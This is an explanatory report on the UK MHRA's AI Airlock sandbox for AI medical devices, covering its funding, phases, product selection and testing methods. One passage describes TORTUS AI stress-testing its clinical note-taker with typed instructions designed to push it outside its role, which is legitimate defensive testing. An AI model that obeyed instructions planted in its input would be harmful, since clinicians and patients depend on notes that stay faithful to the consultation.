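# The MHRA's AI Airlock and its £3.6 million expansion

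## What AI Airlock is and what was awarded in April 2026

AI Airlock is a programme run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The agency uses it to work with developers of AI medical devices and find out where the rules for medical devices don't suit these products well. An AI medical device is software that uses AI and that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Eleven products went through the programme's first two phases, including a system that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report, a tool that answers doctors' questions from national clinical guidelines, and software that detects genetic eye disease.

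On 8 April 2026 the MHRA announced that its parent ministry, the Department of Health and Social Care, had allocated the programme £1.2 million a year for three years, from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in total. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) repeated the yearly figure in June. Some outlets reported £36 million instead, including RQA, a professional body for quality assurance, in its notice *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme* (2026). The most likely cause is the web address of the official announcement, which omits the decimal point and so reads "36 million".

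The funding runs for three years, which the MHRA wrote would let the programme grow "beyond the constraints of yearly financial cycles" and run longer tests. The programme's first two years partly support this. The pilot had to fit inside the financial year 2024–25, and according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency was still building its team while it designed the sandbox. It chose the first candidates in November 2024 and ended testing in March 2025, which left about four months to plan and run the tests. One of the pilot's four formal objectives was to secure money for later years. The government confirmed a second phase only on 17 March 2025, as the MHRA's *Exploring AI in Healthcare* (2025) reported, two weeks before the financial year ended.

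Phase two was rushed as well. Its year began in April 2025, but candidates did not start until October, and testing not until December or January. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the programme's technical experts thought six to twelve months of testing would have been more appropriate.

Budgets explain only part of this. Half of phase two's year went on planning, inviting applications and choosing among them, and a longer award doesn't by itself shorten that work. Phase three has started the same way. Its funding period began in April 2026, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock* overview page dates the launch to 6 October. The award does, however, allow a test to run past the end of March without uncertainty about whether the programme will still exist.

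### When software is a medical device

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carried older EU directives into British law, govern medical devices in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows newer EU regulations. Software, with or without AI, is a medical device under the 2002 Regulations if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease.

A product's intended purpose is what its maker says it is for, including on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. Two programs with identical code can therefore have different legal standing. For example, a step counter sold to joggers would become a medical device if its maker sold it for monitoring heart failure instead.

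A device's intended purpose also determines its risk class. General devices fall into class I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb or III (highest risk), while in vitro diagnostics, which examine samples taken from the body, have their own categories. For most class I devices, the maker checks that its product meets the legal requirements, declares that it does and registers it with the MHRA. From class IIa upwards, the maker must use an Approved Body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates and audits. The Approved Body examines the maker's quality system and its technical and clinical evidence. The maker cannot sell the device under the UKCA mark, the British mark of conformity, until the Approved Body issues a certificate.

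So the MHRA oversees the organisations that check devices, rather than licensing each device itself as it does each medicine. This explains why Team AB, the consortium of Approved Bodies, has been a partner in AI Airlock from the start. An interpretation of the rules that the MHRA reached alone would be little help to a developer whose Approved Body interpreted them differently, and the MHRA said that Team AB's contribution is consistent interpretation.

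Assessment of a device before sale relies on evidence that the maker gathers under conditions it largely controls. After sale, the maker must carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about the device in use and acting on it. Stronger surveillance rules for Great Britain took effect in June 2025. Makers report serious incidents to the MHRA through an online system called MORE, while clinicians and patients can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme. In its annual report for 2024–25, the MHRA argued that closer surveillance after sale gives it the confidence to be more flexible before sale.

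Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its purpose. A hypothetical tool that transcribes GP consultations has a clerical purpose, so it is not a medical device. The MHRA has no remit over it and no Approved Body assesses it, though data protection law still applies.

A year later the company adds a panel that lists possible diagnoses beside the note. The microphone, the underlying model and the customers are all the same, but the company now intends the tool to help with diagnosis, and that makes it a device. Before releasing the panel the company has to:

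- write down the new intended purpose and work out the risk class
- assess the risks, including the risk that a tired doctor accepts a wrong suggestion
- assemble clinical evidence that the suggestions are good enough for that purpose.

If the panel only prompts the doctor's own thinking, the tool may fall in class I, and the company can declare conformity itself. If the output is decisive for the diagnosis, the tool belongs in class IIa or above and needs an Approved Body's certificate. Either way, surveillance duties begin once the panel is on the market.

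Real products seldom change so clearly. A note-taking tool may begin to summarise, then prioritise some symptoms over others, then propose diagnostic codes for the record, and it may be hard to say which release changed its purpose. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government unit that works with regulators to remove barriers to new technology, noted that some of the note-taking tools now in use, known as ambient scribes, fall under the 2002 Regulations, which implies that others do not. Among the roughly 40 applicants to the AI Airlock pilot, the most common difficulty was determining whether the product would count as a device.

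### Why the rules fit AI badly

Many concepts in device law date from a time when regulators were thinking of products that are, in the MHRA's words, "static and functionally deterministic". A static product does not change after it is sold, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A blood pressure monitor comes close to both, so a laboratory test it passes is a fair guide to how it will behave in a clinic five years later.

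The invented note-taking tool fails on both counts. Its maker may replace the underlying model several times a year, and the rules set no clear threshold for when an update needs a fresh assessment. The tool can produce two different notes from the same recording, and one may include a symptom the patient never mentioned. Accents, background noise and the mix of patients differ between surgeries, so good results before sale may not carry over. The tool's purpose can also drift, as already described. Ordinary software can have similar problems, but AI makes them routine.

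AI's changeability and unpredictability are much better grounds for a special programme than a reason officials have sometimes given. In the MHRA's *AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme* (2025), James Pound, the agency's interim executive director for innovation and compliance, said that traditional pathways were not designed for AI's ability to analyse large quantities of data and automate manual work, but ordinary software has done both for decades.

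The MHRA regards the existing rules as a sound foundation, but after phase two it judged that they need targeted clarification, practical guidance and, in some areas, new legislation.

### What a sandbox is, and what this one does not do

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a regulator and firms test how rules apply to new products. Several British regulators run or have run one. The Financial Conduct Authority lets firms test products on real consumers under controls. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, helps organisations that use personal data in new ways. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, has used a sandbox to study machine learning in diagnostic services.

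Some sandboxes give firms data, a testing environment or an alternative route to market. Others bring regulators and firms together to find gaps in the rules. AI Airlock is mainly the second kind, and examines the rules at least as closely as the products. It is named after the airlock on a spacecraft because it separates experimental AI from approved medical technology. The MHRA, drawing on a review of sandboxes for data, acknowledged that sandboxes use a lot of resources and are hard to scale.

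A product that completes its tests in AI Airlock still has to go through whatever assessment its risk class requires before it can be sold. The MHRA stated when it announced the first candidates that selection was not a regulatory approval, and *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*, from the trade outlet Government Transformation, made the same point about the enlarged programme.

The tests are not clinical investigations either. A clinical investigation is a formal study of a device on patients, and the maker must notify the MHRA before it starts. In the pilot, what AI Airlock calls real-world testing meant placing the AI in a working hospital, with anonymised patient data, while making sure that nobody based a decision about a patient on its output. For phase two, the MHRA defined it as the use of retrospective data (old records) or synthetic data (artificial ones). Such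 tests can show how accurate a tool is and how it fits into a doctor's working day, but not directly whether patients do better because of it.

The MHRA states on its overview page that the programme's reports are not formal guidance. Manufacturers therefore cannot treat an AI Airlock finding as the agency's settled view of what the law requires. A finding is only evidence until the agency turns it into guidance or ministers turn it into law.

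Government descriptions have sometimes gone beyond these limits. In *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2024) said developers use the Airlock to validate tools in real clinical settings before full deployment, "ensuring they meet National Health Service standards". The programme cannot ensure this. It issues no certificate, and makers must still demonstrate elsewhere that their products meet the standards.

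Joining AI Airlock is free, but candidates pay for their own studies and for access to data. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* page sets out these terms, and its *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* page repeats them. Public money therefore pays for the regulator's work but not the developers'.

### Partners and dates

The MHRA leads the programme in partnership with the Department of Health and Social Care, the NHS's AI team (the NHS AI Lab at the time of the pilot) and Team AB. The NHS matters because most British patients would encounter these products there. Hospitals and surgeries have to install them, monitor them and report problems.

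The Airlock Committee of Experts is a wider advisory group with members from the Approved Bodies, the NHS, universities and several other public bodies, including the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research. Warren, writing for the Health Research Authority in *Why we’re engaging with the AI Airlock*, says the authority has worked closely with the programme for two years. A clinician-led Governance Board sits above the committee and makes the larger decisions, including the final choice of candidates.

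The AI Airlock launched publicly on 9 May 2024, a month after the MHRA published its AI strategy. The MHRA (2024) initially planned to support between four and six projects, and it selected five. Lenus Health, which was developing a tool to predict risk in patients with chronic lung disease, withdrew. The other four, Philips, AutoMedica, OncoFlow and Newton's Tree, finished. Testing ended in March 2025, and the official overview page lists the pilot as closing in April.

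Phase two formally began in April 2025. The MHRA took applications from 23 June to 14 July and presented seven new candidates on 16 October. On 26 September, it also launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert group that advises it on new rules. The commission draws on the pilot's findings, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025).

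Official sources disagree about when phase two ended. The text of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* gives March 2026, while the report's web page gives May. The dates probably reflect different definitions of the end. March was the end of the financial year, but the candidates with the most extensive tests did not finish testing and analysis until April and May. The award therefore came before phase two had fully finished. Phase three opened for applications in October 2026, focusing on overseeing AI devices throughout their working life, and on 23 November the MHRA and NICE added a separate AI in Mental Health Airlock on the same model.

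### How the award compares with earlier funding

| Phase | Period | Applications | Products that finished | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Spring 2024 to spring 2025 | About 40 | 4 | £1.0 million |
| Phase two | April 2025 to spring 2026 | 51 | 7 | £1 million |
| Phase three | 2026 to 2029 | Call opened October 2026 | None yet | £1.2 million a year |

The pilot's figure comes from the MHRA's annual report for 2024–25, which lists £1.0 million from the Department of Health and Social Care for AI Airlock. Merron told Parliament in October 2024 that the department had invested £9.3 million in the safety and regulation of AI in health and care. That money supported the launch of AI Airlock but also paid for other work, including an advice service for developers and NHS buyers, so it is not the Airlock's budget. The answer contains no breakdown of the total.

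The MHRA announced £1 million for phase two in June 2025. According to the programme report, the Department of Health and Social Care was the funder and the Regulatory Innovation Office provided support. The Office also has a separate £3.6 million fund to help regulators adopt AI in their own work. It described that fund in October 2025, six months before the Airlock award of the same amount, and the two are unrelated.

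Compared with these figures, the April 2026 award is a modest rise. The programme had been receiving about £1 million a year and now receives £1.2 million, a fifth more before inflation. Three years at the old rate would have cost £3 million, so only about £600,000 of the "£3.6 million funding boost" is an increase. The rest is a commitment to continue the existing funding, which is valuable to a team that twice had to plan around the end of a financial year.

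The award, at £1.2 million a year, equals less than 2% of the £64.0 million the department gave the MHRA in 2024–25, but about 15% of the £8.1 million within that total for the core work of regulating devices. Fees from the device industry brought in roughly £4 million more.

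## What the new money is paying for

The £3.6 million pays for phase three of AI Airlock, which opened for applications on 6 October 2026. It begins with a single subject, how to monitor AI devices once hospitals and clinics are using them.

The award does not cover two other MHRA projects. Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research, is paying for the AI in Mental Health Airlock. The agency is still gathering evidence for the other project, a planned sandbox on using AI to assess the safety of medicines.

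### A first wave on devices already in use

The MHRA (2026) announced the award in April and said that details of phase three's design would follow later in the year.

Phase three is narrower than phase two, at least to begin with. Phase two divided its seven products among three problems, which the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists as defining and enforcing a product's intended purpose, managing updates and post-market surveillance, and evaluating AI-powered in vitro diagnostics. Phase three starts with surveillance and the wider oversight of a device throughout its life. The MHRA calls this the "current wave" and refers to a series of "thematic waves", so later rounds may take up other subjects.

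The theme comes from the National Commission, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, the day phase three opened. According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), one of the commission's central conclusions was that regulators rely too heavily on one-time assessments and should assess and monitor AI devices throughout their working lives. In phase three, developers, regulators and healthcare organisations will try to work out how to do that with real products.

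Other planned reforms depend on the answer. The government has committed to exploring staged authorisation, which would let the NHS use promising AI tools earlier, under close supervision, while their makers gather more evidence. For example, the MHRA might accept less evidence than usual and let 20 hospitals use a tool that flags suspected lung tumours on X-rays. Supervising the tool would mean finding out which of the patients it didn't flag turned out to have cancer. That information often reaches hospital records months later, and the maker usually can't see those records. If nobody sends it back, more patients would encounter the tool without anyone knowing how often it misses cancer.

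Phase three will come too late to influence the first of the new rules. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and, by spring 2027, a timetable for carrying out all 44 recommendations. It planned to choose phase three's first wave of participants in November 2026, and at phase two's pace they would start testing early in 2027. Their results could still shape later guidance on surveillance.

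### Who can apply, and on what terms

In phase two, the MHRA asked for AI medical devices and prototypes. Phase three is also open to academics and to developers of related products, if they want to explore the regulatory problems the MHRA has set or propose solutions to them.

The change suits surveillance, since a manufacturer might need tools from organisations that don't make the device being monitored. A university group might have a good statistical method for spotting drift but no device of its own, and a software company might sell hospitals a dashboard that tracks the accuracy of other companies' AI. The idea isn't entirely new, since Newton's Tree took part in the pilot with a service for monitoring other developers' AI.

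It's less clear that academics can afford to take part, because participants in the first two phases paid for their own studies and data. A manufacturer can treat some of that spending as the cost of meeting its legal surveillance duties, but a university group has no such duties and no sales to recover the money from. If the MHRA keeps the same terms, academics will probably need a research grant or a manufacturer as a partner.

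Participants get the attention of the people who interpret the rules. In earlier phases, candidates worked with the regulator on their own tests and took part in simulation workshops, which are roundtable discussions of a regulatory problem. In the pilot, the experts at these workshops came from the MHRA, NICE, the NHS and other organisations.

The MHRA held a webinar for prospective applicants on 22 October. It aimed to choose the first wave in November, which was ambitious because in phase two almost four months passed between opening applications and presenting the candidates. In early December the agency was still advertising the call and had named no participants. It may still have chosen them on time, because it plans to list participants only once they have formally joined.

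### What a three-year budget allows

The MHRA says multi-year funding lets the Airlock use "more ambitious, longer-term testing models". A simple calculation shows that longer tests are close to essential for surveillance.

A tool might detect 95% of cancers when it goes on sale, and a change of scanner at one hospital might reduce this to 90%. If the hospital diagnoses ten cancers a month, a four-month test covers 40 cases. The tool would miss about two of them at its original accuracy and about four at the lower one. But even at its original accuracy, it would miss four or more about one time in seven by chance, so the test couldn't reliably show whether the tool had become worse. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), telling 95% from 90% takes roughly 185 cases, or about a year and a half at this hospital.

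Five hospitals of the same size could together supply 185 cases in about four months, if the same fall in accuracy affected all of them. But only a longer test can reveal a problem that begins in the ninth month, such as a winter change in the mix of patients or an update to the model, however many hospitals take part.

The award's third financial year ends in March 2029, about 28 months after the end of November 2026. That leaves enough time for a first wave to test for the six to twelve months that phase two's technical experts recommended, and for a second wave to follow or overlap with it.

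Longer tests also use more of the team's time, and the yearly budget has grown by only a fifth. In phase two, seven products spent roughly four months each in testing, or 28 product-months in the year. A fifth more would be about 34, enough to test only three products for a full year. This estimate is probably too low, because much of phase two's work went into planning and selection, which a longer test doesn't have to repeat. Even so, the MHRA can't start new cohorts of seven every year and test each product three times as long on £1.2 million. It will have to take fewer products, supervise each one less closely or get partners to do more of the work.

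Experience suggests that the MHRA will find it hard to limit the number of candidates. It planned to recruit up to four in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* but ended up with seven.

In June 2026 the MHRA published three priorities for phase three: aligning the programme with the agency's policy priorities, making the sandbox sustainable over the long term and turning findings into clear guidance. The published design already achieves the first, since its theme comes from recommendations the government has accepted. Using waves is a reasonable start on sustainability, but the agency still has to show that it can run long tests on a nearly flat budget. No sandbox design can guarantee that findings will become clear guidance. Phase two produced recommendations for new guidance on updates agreed in advance, intended purpose and AI-powered in vitro diagnostics, and the draft promised for December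 2026 will be an early sign of whether the MHRA can turn such recommendations into usable documents.

### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

In November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock, which applies the main programme's methods to digital mental health technologies that use AI. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) gave examples of these technologies, from therapeutic AI support to virtual reality therapy with AI built in.

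The announcement also cited research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. That figure shows strong demand, but it doesn't measure the use of medical devices, because only some of these chatbots have a medical purpose. A chatbot sold to treat mild depression is a medical device, but a general-purpose assistant offered with no medical claims usually isn't, even if thousands of depressed people confide in it. The sandbox can directly help companies whose chatbots are devices. It may also help regulators see where the boundary causes problems, but it gives them no new power over companies whose chatbots fall outside it.

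Some of the safety problems are common to any product built on a language model. Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026) pointed to responses that vary with what the user enters and behaviour that changes when developers update a model. Developers have to identify the risks and decide how to manage inappropriate output when users may be in distress. For a therapy chatbot, that might mean testing what it does when someone first mentions suicide an hour into a conversation, and repeating the test after every update. The programme includes people with lived experience of mental health conditions as well as clinicians and technical experts, partly because software tests alone can miss practical problems such as users misunderstanding a product's responses.

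A product can be safe enough to sell and still not be worth buying for the NHS, so NICE looks at how well it works and what it costs. AI makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a developer replaces its chatbot's underlying model twice during a year-long trial, the result may not apply to the version the NHS would buy. NICE is taking part through its HTA Lab, where it can test new evaluation methods without affecting its current evaluations.

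The sandbox's stated purpose has changed since the agencies first described it. In November 2025 the MHRA said the sandbox would let companies test new tools with the regulator before wider use in the NHS. In a June 2026 newsletter, the MHRA (2026) described it as a place to test ways to manage AI's risks, where companies could try out "new evaluation tools" with the regulator, NICE and a network of experts. The later description is closer to what the main AI Airlock does, and in it the MHRA promises developers less. As in the main programme, candidates must still meet the usual device requirements, and Business Quarter noted that taking part doesn't guarantee that the NHS will adopt a product.

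Applications close at 2pm on 22 January 2027, and shortlisted candidates then face further assessment. Developers have about two months to apply, compared with three weeks in phase two. The MHRA expects the British Standards Institution to publish a related standard, which the MHRA sponsored, in early 2027, around the time the agencies are choosing candidates. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* page, the standard will recommend how to design clinical studies of these products, including what to compare them with, which outcomes to measure and how long to follow patients. If the standard is published on time, candidates will have a common starting point for discussing evidence.

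### Who pays for the mental health work

Wellcome is funding the mental health airlock. It has funded work by the MHRA and NICE on digital mental health since 2023, and in November 2025 the MHRA announced another £2 million from Wellcome, running to autumn 2028. The agency listed a mental health airlock among the projects this money would support, more than four months before it announced the £3.6 million. The launch announcement in 2026 again described the airlock as part of the Wellcome-funded programme.

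As well as the sandbox, the £2 million pays for work on the quality of evidence for these products and on cooperation with regulators abroad.

The £3.6 million may still help the mental health Airlock indirectly. The MHRA presents that scheme as an early example of how a multi-year AI Airlock can serve as a framework for specialist areas, and the two teams held a joint conference in June 2026. Staff on the main programme have presumably shared methods and advice, some of it during time that the Department of Health and Social Care pays for. But Wellcome funds the mental health Airlock, so its candidates and findings will not be results of the £3.6 million award, even though they carry the Airlock name.

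### The planned sandbox for medicines safety

The third project, Beyond ADMET, is about medicines rather than devices. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, the properties that determine how a drug moves through the body and whether it does harm. Researchers increasingly use AI to predict these properties, for example by estimating from a molecule's structure whether it is likely to damage the liver.

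A drug company that uses such a model to choose which molecules to develop isn't diagnosing or treating anyone with it, so the model generally isn't a medical device. The regulator has to decide how far to trust a model's prediction when judging whether a medicine is safe, which is a matter for medicines law rather than device law. Beyond ADMET therefore probably falls outside the award, which the department made to a programme for AI medical devices.

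The sandbox doesn't exist yet. In September 2026 the MHRA opened a call for evidence to help design it. Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) reported that the agency was asking about barriers to validating models, accessing data and meeting regulations. Organisations can respond until 22 December 2026, even if they don't yet use AI for medicines safety.

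## How products are selected and tested

The two completed rounds of AI Airlock drew about 90 applications and ended with eleven finished projects. The MHRA used much the same methods in both.

### From application to cohort

Developers who wanted to join the pilot had two weeks to apply, from 23 September to 7 October 2024. They had to intend their product to be a medical device that used AI, have the legal right to market it in the UK and commit to working with the programme team. The MHRA then considered four criteria:

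- The product could benefit patients.
- It was innovative, or used existing technology in a new way.
- It raised a regulatory problem.
- The proposal was ready to test.

The third criterion is unusual. A grant scheme might favour a good product that fits the existing rules comfortably, but the MHRA would learn little from testing one in a sandbox.

The MHRA was inconsistent about how many criteria a product had to meet. It asked for "one or more" on its application form, *AI Airlock Pilot*, but promised on its web page, *CLOSED AI Airlock pilot call for applications*, not to select any product that didn't fulfil the criteria. Readiness mattered a great deal in practice, because applicants needed their own data and, unless they only wanted a workshop, their own test environment.

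Two members of the Airlock team reviewed each application independently. Their verdict stood unless they disagreed, in which case a larger group discussed the application and either rejected it or invited the applicant to an interview. The team also considered how much staff time the applicant and the MHRA could spare. It shortlisted nine of about 40 applications, and the MHRA chose five after interviews. One, Lenus Health, withdrew after going into administration, a form of insolvency, which left four.

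According to the MHRA's pilot report, about 77% of applicants had 50 or fewer employees, and only two were large companies. The MHRA suggested that large organisations may have needed more than the two weeks allowed to get internal approval. Phase two allowed three weeks, but 76% of its 51 applications still came from micro and small enterprises. About two-thirds of the products were prototypes or in pre-clinical work, and only 14%, or about seven, were already on the market. Phase three will probably need more marketed products so that it can monitor devices in use.

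In both rounds the MHRA promised a "portfolio approach", which means choosing products partly for what it can learn from them as a group. Each of the pilot's four products had a different problem. Some people interviewed for the pilot's evaluation thought future rounds should concentrate on one technology or a set of related problems, and phase two did so. The team interviewed longlisted applicants and proposed seven products grouped under three problems. The Governance Board agreed in September 2025.

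Each group had one "multi-environment" candidate, which ran its own tests and joined a workshop. The other one or two were "simulation" candidates, which only took part in a workshop. So only three of the seven organisations in phase two ran their own tests.

Grouping lets the MHRA compare different products that face the same problem. For example, a note-taking tool and a weight-loss coach can both drift towards giving medical advice. But an applicant can meet every criterion and still lose its place because its problem doesn't match the others'.

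The MHRA considered more than how often applicants raised a problem when it chose what to study. Three of the pilot's four finalists wanted to study whether a product counts as a device, the most common problem. The team preferred less explored problems and knew that other regulatory partners were already looking at this one, so it didn't take up the question until phase two. It did so although only 7% of the problems that applicants selected on the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2* form concerned the scope of a product's intended purpose. The most popular choice, interaction between people and AI, made up 13%.

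### The eleven products

| Round | Product and maker | Use | Problem studied | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | AutoImpression, Philips | Drafts the summary of a radiology report | Using artificial reports as test data, and a language model to check them | Virtual |
| Pilot | SmartGuideline, AutoMedica | Answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidance | Reducing false and inconsistent answers | Virtual, workshop |
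| Pilot | OncoFlow, OncoFlow | Helps cancer teams plan treatment | Explaining AI output, and whether this reduces performance | Virtual, workshop |
| Pilot | FAMOS, Newton's Tree | Monitors other developers' AI in hospitals | Spotting changes in data, accuracy and users' reliance on AI | Real-world, workshop |
| Phase two | TORTUS, TORTUS AI | Drafts notes and letters from consultations | When note-taking becomes support for clinical decisions | Workshop, virtual, real-world |
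| Phase two | Nu and Aegis, Numan | Coaches weight-loss patients (Nu) and checks the coach's messages (Aegis) | When a wellbeing product becomes a medical device | Workshop |
| Phase two | PANProfiler Colorectal, Panakeia | Examines bowel cancer slides for a marker that guides treatment | Defining accuracy when laboratories differ | Workshop, virtual (real-world unclear) |
| Phase two | Octopath, Octopath | Measures features of cancer tissue on slides | Evaluating performance and managing updates | Workshop |
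| Phase two | Safe Summarisation, NHS England | Summarises a patient's hospital stay | Monitoring and updating a tool through an NHS data platform | Workshop, virtual, real-world |
| Phase two | Eye2Gene, Eye2Gene Ltd | Helps diagnose genetic eye disease from retinal scans | Monitoring a device when patients are few | Workshop |
| Phase two | DeepX AI, DeepX Health | Helps clinicians triage skin lesions | Monitoring accuracy across skin tones | Workshop |

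Even products in the same group can differ widely in regulatory status. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* describes PANProfiler as already approved for NHS use and validated on more than 4,700 British samples, and DeepX AI as not yet having the UKCA mark. Numan held that Nu, in its current form, wasn't a medical device, but the company was eligible because the MHRA also accepted developers who aimed for their product to become one.

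### From orientation to review

Successful applicants signed legally non-binding terms of engagement and worked with an MHRA case manager. The agency could remove a candidate that no longer met its commitments. Each project then went through four steps, as the TORTUS project illustrates.

The first was orientation, in which MHRA staff and the company studied the product and the rules that applied to it. TORTUS was already on sale as a class I device, and its maker had declared conformity itself. The question was whether text the AI added to a note without support from the consultation could influence a diagnosis or prescription, and so take the product beyond its intended purpose.

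The two sides then wrote a test plan, with hypotheses, methods, a timetable and likely risks. TORTUS AI first considered a long list of variables, including consultation length, the note template and incomplete recordings, but dropped many of them. Users can customise templates, for example, so there are hundreds, and testing each properly would have needed a huge sample. The final plan concentrated on two safety features and the extra information that clinicians can type in.

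The third step was testing, during which the MHRA also examined the relevant rules. The fourth was review, in which phase two's candidates spent about a month analysing their results and wrote case studies. The MHRA drew its own findings and recommendations from these case studies.

All this takes a lot of staff time. Pilot teams met the MHRA at least weekly, and some found the test plan took longer than expected. But candidates told the pilot's evaluators that they would have had to do much of the work eventually anyway. In the MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase*, Yinnon Dolev of Philips credited the weekly meetings with speeding up the company's development work.

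### What each test setting can show

In phase two, the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, ran three in-person simulation workshops in February 2026. Regulators, clinicians, Approved Bodies, developers and patient representatives discussed general questions and then split into rooms, each covering one product. Numan, for example, presented successive versions of its AI coach. The first gave general lifestyle advice, and later ones explained blood tests and remembered the patient's history. The company asked at what point the coach would become a medical device.

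A workshop like this can show where experts disagree about the rules without patient data or even a working product, but it can't show how the software behaves. The results depend on who attends and how the organisers record the discussion. In the pilot, MHRA staff took notes instead of recording the sessions so that people would speak freely, and they had no structured method for analysing what they heard. The agency therefore treats those findings as exploratory.

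In a virtual test, the developer runs the software on real or artificial data away from clinical work. Developers can repeat the same case many times and include inputs meant to make the software fail. TORTUS AI used roughly 490 simulated consultations, mostly from public research datasets, and added typed instructions designed to make the tool act outside its role. The weakness is that simulated consultations are tidier than real ones. Patients and doctors interrupt each other less, for instance, and TORTUS AI's set contained a disproportionate number of infections.

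Testing in the third setting, "real-world", involved working alongside hospital doctors in the pilot but used old or artificial data in phase two. Robin (2025) explained in the MHRA blog post *Building on the Spirit of Exploration* that these data are similar to those in a virtual test, but the testing happens in a clinical setting.

This makes it unclear which tests Panakeia carried out. According to the MHRA's phase two report, all three multi-environment candidates carried out virtual and real-world tests, but in DigitalHealth.London's *Panakeia joins digital health companies shaping the future of AIaMD regulation*, the company described plans for only workshops and a virtual test. Both accounts may be right, because a study of archived slides could count as either a virtual or a real-world test.

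TORTUS AI's real-world test was closer to live use than the phase two definition suggests. While clinicians used the product as normal, the company ran their consultations through a parallel system with its safety features switched on and off. It called this a shadow run and didn't store the patient data. In the test, one feature that had worked well against the planted instructions made no significant difference, because users rarely typed such instructions in real consultations.

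Even a good real-world test leaves out much of what happens when a tool is used in practice. Suppose a hospital runs a cancer-detection tool on 1,000 of last year's chest X-rays. The tool flags 45 of the 50 patients who turned out to have cancer, along with 100 who didn't. The hospital learns something useful about the tool's accuracy, but not whether radiologists would have believed the 45 correct warnings, or whether those patients would have started treatment sooner and lived longer. The 100 false alarms had no consequences in the test, but in practice they might lead to 100 unnecessary CT scans and a longer queue for other patients.

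Including doctors in the test answers some of these questions, since researchers can see whether the doctors accept the AI's suggestions. But doctors may behave differently when they know their answers won't affect a patient. To find out whether a tool improves patients' health, researchers have to let it influence care, which usually means a clinical investigation or a study after the product goes on sale.

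### How a gap becomes a recommendation

While candidates tested their products, the MHRA looked for rules that suited those products badly, which it calls regulatory gap analysis. In the pilot, each project team first divided its problem into smaller questions. The team, the candidate, Team AB and the programme's expert committee then suggested relevant laws, standards and guidance, usually 30 to 40 documents per project. If they found almost nothing on a subject, they widened the search. For example, they found no guidance on checking artificial text, so they considered documents on artificial data in general.

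The team then chose five to ten documents to read closely. It extracted the relevant clauses and compared them with what a developer of that kind of AI would need to know.

The pilot team used "gap" for any area that could be improved. A gap could be a loophole in legislation, unclear wording in guidance, or a sound rule that nobody had explained how to apply to AI. The MHRA's phase two definition is similar, covering rules that are ambiguous, incomplete, outdated or poorly matched to AI's risks. Such a broad definition is useful for collecting problems, but it makes the number of gaps a poor measure of how defective the law is, because the fixes might range from an extra paragraph of guidance to an Act of Parliament.

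In AutoMedica's project, for example, the team identified 31 documents relevant to AI that produces false statements and closely read six of them, the 2002 Regulations and five technical standards on quality management, risk management, software and usability. These require manufacturers to control risks, but the team found too little in them on how to detect unpredictable output or test software that can answer the same question in different ways. AutoMedica's tests suggested that making the model answer from retrieved guidelines reduced false statements, and experts discussed the wider risks at a workshop. Drawing on the document review, tests and workshop, the MHRA recommended exploring how its approach to risk management could accommodate techniques such as retrieval.

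This is a reasonable way to find problems quickly, but it isn't a systematic review. The team chose the six documents partly because it had access to them, and it didn't read the other 25 in depth. One of those 25 may already answer a question the team recorded as a gap. The MHRA acknowledged that it may have missed relevant material and that it and the candidates had read different sets of documents.

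In phase two, the MHRA compared the gap analysis with the case studies and workshop discussions to find recurring points. It reported that workshop experts had validated the key findings. However, the workshops took place in February, and the multi-environment candidates didn't finish testing and analysis until April or May. The workshop experts can therefore only have checked provisional conclusions, although the agency also held working sessions with its expert committee.

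### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Andrew Goddard, a consultant gastroenterologist in Derby, chairs the Governance Board. In the pilot, members of the board and the expert committee signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests.

These declarations matter because the people who oversee AI Airlock can have a stake in it. For instance, NHS England had representatives on the phase two board, which approved the seven candidates, including NHS England's own Safe Summarisation tool. There's a good argument for including a tool that hospitals across the country might use. But declaring an interest only discloses the conflict, and a member has to stay out of the decision to remove it.

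Applicants also have to share commercial information with the programme. *Data Protection and Privacy Information*, the MHRA's privacy notice for the pilot, allowed the programme team and the board to see applications, which the MHRA would keep for six years. The MHRA could also have to release information under freedom of information law, although that law has exemptions for trade secrets and confidential material.

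The notice doesn't list Team AB among the organisations that would receive applications. But applicants agreed on the form that the MHRA could share their applications with the programme's partners, which include Team AB. An applicant could reasonably want this clarified, since a member of Team AB might later assess the applicant's product.

### Who carries out the tests

Candidates largely test their own products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) states that candidates alone carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and the analysis. The MHRA helped to frame the hypotheses and advised on methods. Candidates also wrote the case studies, which aren't MHRA policy.

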